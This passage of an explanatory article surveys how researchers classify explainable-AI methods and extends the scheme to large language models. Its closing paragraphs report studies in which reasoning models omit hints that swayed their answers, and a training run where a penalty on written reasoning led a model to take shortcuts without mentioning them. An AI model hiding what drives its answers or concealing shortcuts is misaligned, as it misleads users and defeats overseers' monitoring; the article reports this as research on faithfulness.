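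The survey lists relevance propagation and rule extraction as model-agnostic, but relevance propagation does not fit that category because it needs the network's internals. The same is true of rule extraction that derives if-then rules from a network's individual units, though another kind treats the network as a black box and does belong there. Carrillo and colleagues modelled their table of methods on the survey's but moved relevance propagation to the model-specific group. Bodria and colleagues label relevance propagation model-agnostic in their table for tabular data and model-specific in their table for images.

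TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's 1996 method for extracting decision trees, presents the opposite problem. Bodria and colleagues call it model-specific because its inventors designed it for neural networks. But it learns its tree from the network's outputs, so in principle it would work on other models. So whether a method counts as model-specific can depend on whether it is classified by the models it was designed for or by what it requires of a model.

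### Six combinations out of eight

Three criteria with two categories each allow eight combinations. The table gives examples of those that exist.

| | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsic, model-specific** | The points on the loan card | One applicant's sum on the card |
| **Intrinsic, model-agnostic** | None | None |
| **Post-hoc, model-specific** | Rules extracted from a network's units | Layer-wise relevance propagation |
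| **Post-hoc, model-agnostic** | Partial dependence plot | LIME, counterfactual explanation |

The second row is empty because people understand an intrinsically interpretable model by reading its parts, such as points, rules or curves, which are specific to that kind of model. Barbiero and colleagues and the online guide *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* both count all intrinsic explainers as model-specific. An analyst could draw a partial dependence plot of the loan card, but that explanation would be post-hoc even though the card is interpretable. The criteria are therefore not independent, since every intrinsic explanation is model-specific and every model-agnostic explanation is post-hoc.

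Bodria and colleagues label a few methods as both intrinsic and model-agnostic, but at least three of these are doubtful exceptions to the rule that intrinsic methods are model-specific. MMD-critic and its variant ProtoDash can summarise a dataset before any model exists, so they need not explain a model. Scalable-BRL produces a rule list, which is an interpretable model, and the rules explain only that model.

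## How later surveys and practitioners used and changed the scheme

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the survey's diagram of categories and sorted fifteen methods of explaining such agents. They classed three methods as intrinsic and twelve as post-hoc, and listed three of the twelve as both global and local. They describe the survey's classifications as rough, "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive".

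One of the methods they call intrinsic, PIRL, trains a neural network to drive a simulated racing car, then searches for a human-readable program that drives as much like the network as possible. The program is at first a surrogate model, but it counts as intrinsic because it then drives the car itself. In tests, the network drove faster laps, but the program steered more smoothly, coped better with noise and blocked sensors, and did better on unfamiliar tracks. A bank could likewise train a small decision tree to imitate its network, then let the tree decide on loans. Applicants would no longer need to worry about how well the tree matched the network, because the network would not be making the decisions.

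Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, also drew on Adadi and Berrada, along with Guidotti and colleagues. They kept the distinction between global and local, and replaced "intrinsic" with "self-explaining". They then sorted fifty papers on systems that process language:

| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-explaining** | 35 | 1 |
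| **Post-hoc** | 11 | 3 |

Danilevsky and colleagues found few global explanations partly because they chose to focus on explanations of single outputs. They found many self-explaining methods because they defined the category differently. Adadi and Berrada call a model intrinsically interpretable if people can understand it, whereas Danilevsky and colleagues call an approach self-explaining if it produces the explanation along with the prediction, using information the model generates while making that prediction. A neural network can do this even if nobody can follow its calculation. Attention weights therefore count as self-explaining, although Danilevsky and colleagues say it is still unsettled how much attention explains. Their table lists layer-wise relevance propagation under both headings.

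Lipton, Ribeiro and others had drawn the original distinctions before 2018, so later authors who use them did not necessarily take them from the survey. Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, use all three pairs to describe tools that help doctors make decisions. They credit other reviews and a textbook by Christoph Molnar, and their reference list does not include Adadi and Berrada. They also add a distinction between methods that suit one type of data and methods that suit any, because explaining a decision about a scan takes a different approach from explaining one about a table of test results.

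### Reviews that compared the classifications

Researchers published so many classifications that others began to review them. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, knew of six from 2021 alone, and compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021. Speith found that, overall, the papers had only the three distinctions in common. Speith picked the papers as representative instead of searching systematically, and Adadi and Berrada's survey is neither among them nor in the reference list. The result is therefore good evidence that the field had settled on these distinctions, but little evidence of how much the survey contributed to that.

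The agreement did not extend to individual methods. LIME appears under "surrogate model", "explanation by simplification" and "feature importance" in different papers. A newcomer would probably not guess that "simplification" means using a surrogate. All these labels are accurate, because LIME builds a surrogate to estimate how much each input matters. Counterfactual explanations appear as "local explanation" in one paper and "example-based explanation" in another. Both labels fit, since the first describes the scope and the second describes what the user receives.

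Some of the differences are contradictions. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both estimate how much each input contributed to a neural network's output. One paper says DeepLIFT works by changing the inputs and integrated gradients does not, while another says the reverse.

Speith traces much of the confusion to papers that mix different criteria for classifying methods. Some classify methods by how they work and others by what they produce. Several show simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation in one diagram as if they were mutually exclusive, though LIME plausibly belongs to all four. Adadi and Berrada's four families of technique overlap for the same reason.

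Speith proposes a combined classification that keeps the three original criteria and adds separate ones for how a method works, what it produces and the format of its output. A method can have several entries under one criterion, so LIME can be both a surrogate and a measure of feature relevance. Speith also suggests a searchable database of methods, and a decision tree that leads users to a suitable type of method through questions such as whether the system they want to explain already exists.

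The combined classification still needs more detail in places. It puts counterfactual explanations in the same category as TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, matters when a network recognises zebras. A counterfactual explains one decision, for example by showing an applicant what to change, whereas TCAV describes a whole class of images. Speith suggests subcategories to separate the two.

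Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, merge the terms of more than fifty surveys. They take their definitions of "global" and "local" from Adadi and Berrada, but think that scope and access to the model's internals cover only a small part of what matters in practice. Their classification follows the steps of building an explanation system, from defining the problem to choosing the method and measuring how well it works. It therefore includes evaluation, which was a separate axis in the 2018 survey.

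They also replace the choice between intrinsic and post-hoc with four options, adding two categories between the original ones. "Blended" models combine a readable part with an unreadable one, and "self-explaining" models produce an explanation as an extra output. The self-explaining group includes attention and ProtoPNet, an image network that can support the label "sparrow" by showing that the bird's beak looks like the beaks of other sparrows. Rudin and colleagues use networks of this kind to argue that neural networks can be interpretable. Putting such networks in a separate category recognises what they offer without treating them as equal to a loan card that anyone can check by hand.

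### Categories in between, and new criteria

Other researchers added middle categories to the remaining two pairs. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2019) put "cohort" between local and global, for explanations that cover a subgroup. For example, a doctor who wants to know how a drug model behaves for patients with a certain gene needs a cohort explanation. The 2018 survey already listed groups of predictions as a level of scope, but the new term puts them on an equal footing with local and global.

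Sokol and Flach also add a category, "model class-specific", between model-specific and model-agnostic. A technique for any linear model belongs there, whereas one that works only for decision trees is model-specific. Abusitta, Li and Fung's *Survey on Explainable AI* (2024) has a similar category, "model-semi-agnostic", for techniques that work on some kinds of model but not all. The survey applies this category only to post-hoc techniques, and leaves global and local out of the main branches of its scheme.

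Schwalbe and Finzel use "hybrid" slightly differently, for a method that needs some of a model's intermediate results but not its full architecture. Their example, DeepRED, extracts rules from a neural network one layer at a time.

| The survey's pair | Categories that later authors put in between |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic and post-hoc | Blended and self-explaining (Schwalbe and Finzel) |
| Global and local | Cohort (Sokol and Flach) |
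| Model-specific and model-agnostic | Model class-specific (Sokol and Flach), model-semi-agnostic (Abusitta and colleagues), hybrid (Schwalbe and Finzel) |

The last row has three entries because the survey's criterion combines two questions. "Model class-specific" and "semi-agnostic" describe how many kinds of model a technique fits, while "hybrid" describes how much of the model it needs to see. The answers often go together, but TREPAN is an exception. A bank that buys a score from a company that keeps its model secret cares mainly about how much of the model a technique needs to see, while a bank that expects to replace its own model next year cares more about how many kinds of model the technique fits.

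The middle categories are only a small part of what Sokol and Flach propose. They want every explanation method to come with a fact sheet covering more than thirty properties, and they wrote one for LIME as an example. The properties cover safety, such as how much an explanation reveals about the people in the training data, and evidence, such as whether anyone has tested the method on users. Sokol and Flach also warn that software may lack a property that the method has in theory, so a fact sheet should state whether it describes the method or the software. Speith objects that so many properties make the reader lose the overview that a classification should provide. Adadi and Berrada had made much the same complaint about Guidotti and colleagues.

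Speith took the criterion for output format from Vilone and Longo. Their *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (2021) sorts more than 200 papers by whether the explanation consists of numbers, rules, text, pictures or a mixture. They argue that developers can make good use of rules, which set out a model's logic compactly, that the public prefers to be told which inputs mattered most, and that many people find bare numbers hard to understand.

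The format of an explanation does not have to match the kind of model. A random forest consists of decision trees, which people can write out as rules, but the Feature Tweaking method explains it with numbers that show how much the inputs would have to change to alter the result. Vilone and Longo overstate the novelty of considering format when they say that no earlier classification had done so. Guidotti and colleagues had already sorted methods by whether they produce a tree, a set of rules or something else, and Danilevsky and colleagues had separated the technique that derives an explanation from the way a designer presents it.

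### Textbooks and official guidance

The third edition of Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* added a chapter, *Goals of Interpretability*, that draws on the survey's four reasons for explaining. The chapter keeps three of them (to justify, to improve and to discover) and treats control as part of improvement, since people look for a model's faults to fix them. Molnar's example comes from a competition to predict water supply. An importance measure showed that snow in the surrounding mountains was the most useful input, so Molnar looked for better snow data, which helped improve the predictions. The officials who would act on the forecasts instead needed a report explaining why a particular forecast was unusually low. Molnar admits that researchers who propose new methods, Molnar included, rarely discuss which goal a method serves.

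The University of York's guidance on the safety of autonomous systems relies on the survey more directly. In *Interpretability techniques*, Ward uses it as the main review of available methods and applies all three distinctions. Ward points out that every intrinsic technique in the survey is also global, because Adadi and Berrada count a model as intrinsic only if people can understand the whole of it. By contrast, the table from Danilevsky and colleagues lists 35 local self-explaining methods and only one global one, so a reader who treats "intrinsic" and "self-explaining" as synonyms will misread one of the two sources.

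Ward advises engineers to write down what they need before turning to the categories. For example, they may need to explain individual decisions in order to find the cause of an accident, which suggests a local method. They should then check that the explanation suits its audience and is faithful to the system. Some techniques give explanations that are too technical for most doctors, even when they meet the other requirements.

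The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also uses parts of the scheme. Its report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) separates "self-interpretable" models from post-hoc explanations, and divides the latter into local and global. The four principles, which are separate from this classification, are that a system should give reasons, its users should understand them, the reasons should be accurate, and the system should recognise cases it was not built to handle.

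The UK ICO's guidance distinguishes local from global explanations when it discusses techniques, but its main list describes what a person may want to know, including the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, and what data went into it. No technique in the survey would tell a refused applicant whom to contact for a review. Standards are another reason to provide explanations. Schwalbe and Finzel cite a draft International Organization for Standardization (ISO) document on road vehicles that explicitly requires explainability for machine learning components.

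### Whether the categories help anyone choose

The three distinctions can rule methods out. A bank that cannot see inside a purchased model needs a model-agnostic method, and if it has to explain one refusal, it needs a local one. Those two requirements still leave LIME, SHAP, individual curves and counterfactual explanations, which may give different answers.

The drug model from earlier shows how this can happen. For a patient who lacks the gene and takes a dose of 2, SHAP attributes 1.5 of the predicted benefit to the gene and 0.5 to the dose. If LIME explains the same prediction using only variations that also lack the gene, it gives a slope of 1 for the dose and no effect for the gene. SHAP therefore ranks the gene first and LIME ranks the dose first, although both methods are post-hoc, local and model-agnostic. Both results are correct, because SHAP compares the patient with the average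 of all patients, whereas LIME estimates the effect of small changes to this patient's data.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured such differences for six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all of which explain single predictions after training. One of their measures compares the k inputs that each method ranks highest:

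agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

If one method's top three reasons for a refusal are debt, past default and income, and another's are debt, age and past default, the agreement is 2/3. On real datasets the methods often disagreed. Krishna and colleagues also asked data scientists how they handled these disagreements, and found that many relied on ad hoc rules of thumb.

An applicant could receive different reasons for the same refusal depending on which method the bank's staff preferred. A bank that wanted to look fair could choose the method that put the least weight on a questionable input. The survey's categories do not prevent this, because they are not based on what each method compares the applicant with. Someone choosing between LIME and SHAP needs to know whether the question is "Why did this applicant score lower than average?" or "What would happen if this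 applicant's debt fell slightly?"

### Large language models

The survey's categories easily cover some of the research on large language models. For example, researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which parts of a network carry out which steps of its calculation. Their work is post-hoc because they study a trained network, and model-specific because they need access to its internals.

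Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a model from the AI company Anthropic by training a new set of units to imitate parts of the network. They designed the units so that few are active at once and many correspond to a recognisable idea. They could then trace how these units affected each other as the model answered a question. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, units for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a heat map, because the researchers changed the step they had identified and the answer changed as they predicted.

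The trace is a local explanation because it covers one answer, but a unit for Texas means roughly the same thing in many other prompts, which makes it part of a global explanation too. The method also depends on an imitation of the network, so, like any surrogate, it can misrepresent the original.

The model's own account of its work is harder to classify. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to add 36 and 59. Inside the network, one path estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

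That account came after the answer, but many newer models write out their reasoning first. Such reasoning is not intrinsic in the survey's sense, because the written steps come from a calculation with billions of numbers that the reader never sees. It is not post-hoc either, because the model writes it while working on the question, not through a separate procedure after training. The reasoning is partly an explanation of the answer and partly a cause of it, because each new word the model writes depends on the earlier ones.

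"Self-explaining", in Danilevsky and colleagues' sense, fits better. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, likewise argue that researchers should look beyond intrinsic and post-hoc explanation. One alternative they discuss is a model that produces both an answer and an explanation. They stress that researchers must still show that any new approach gives faithful explanations, because a false but convincing explanation gives people unjustified confidence.

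*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) added hints to questions to test whether models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. If a model changed its answer to match a hint, the hint had presumably influenced the answer, and a faithful account would mention the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These models are now old, and the test covers only one kind of omission, but it shows that reasoning can look complete while leaving out what decided the answer.

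Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google (October 2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describes a training run in which it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts affect a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise a model's written reasoning. Reasoning trained with the penalty would still count as self-explaining, as it would without it.
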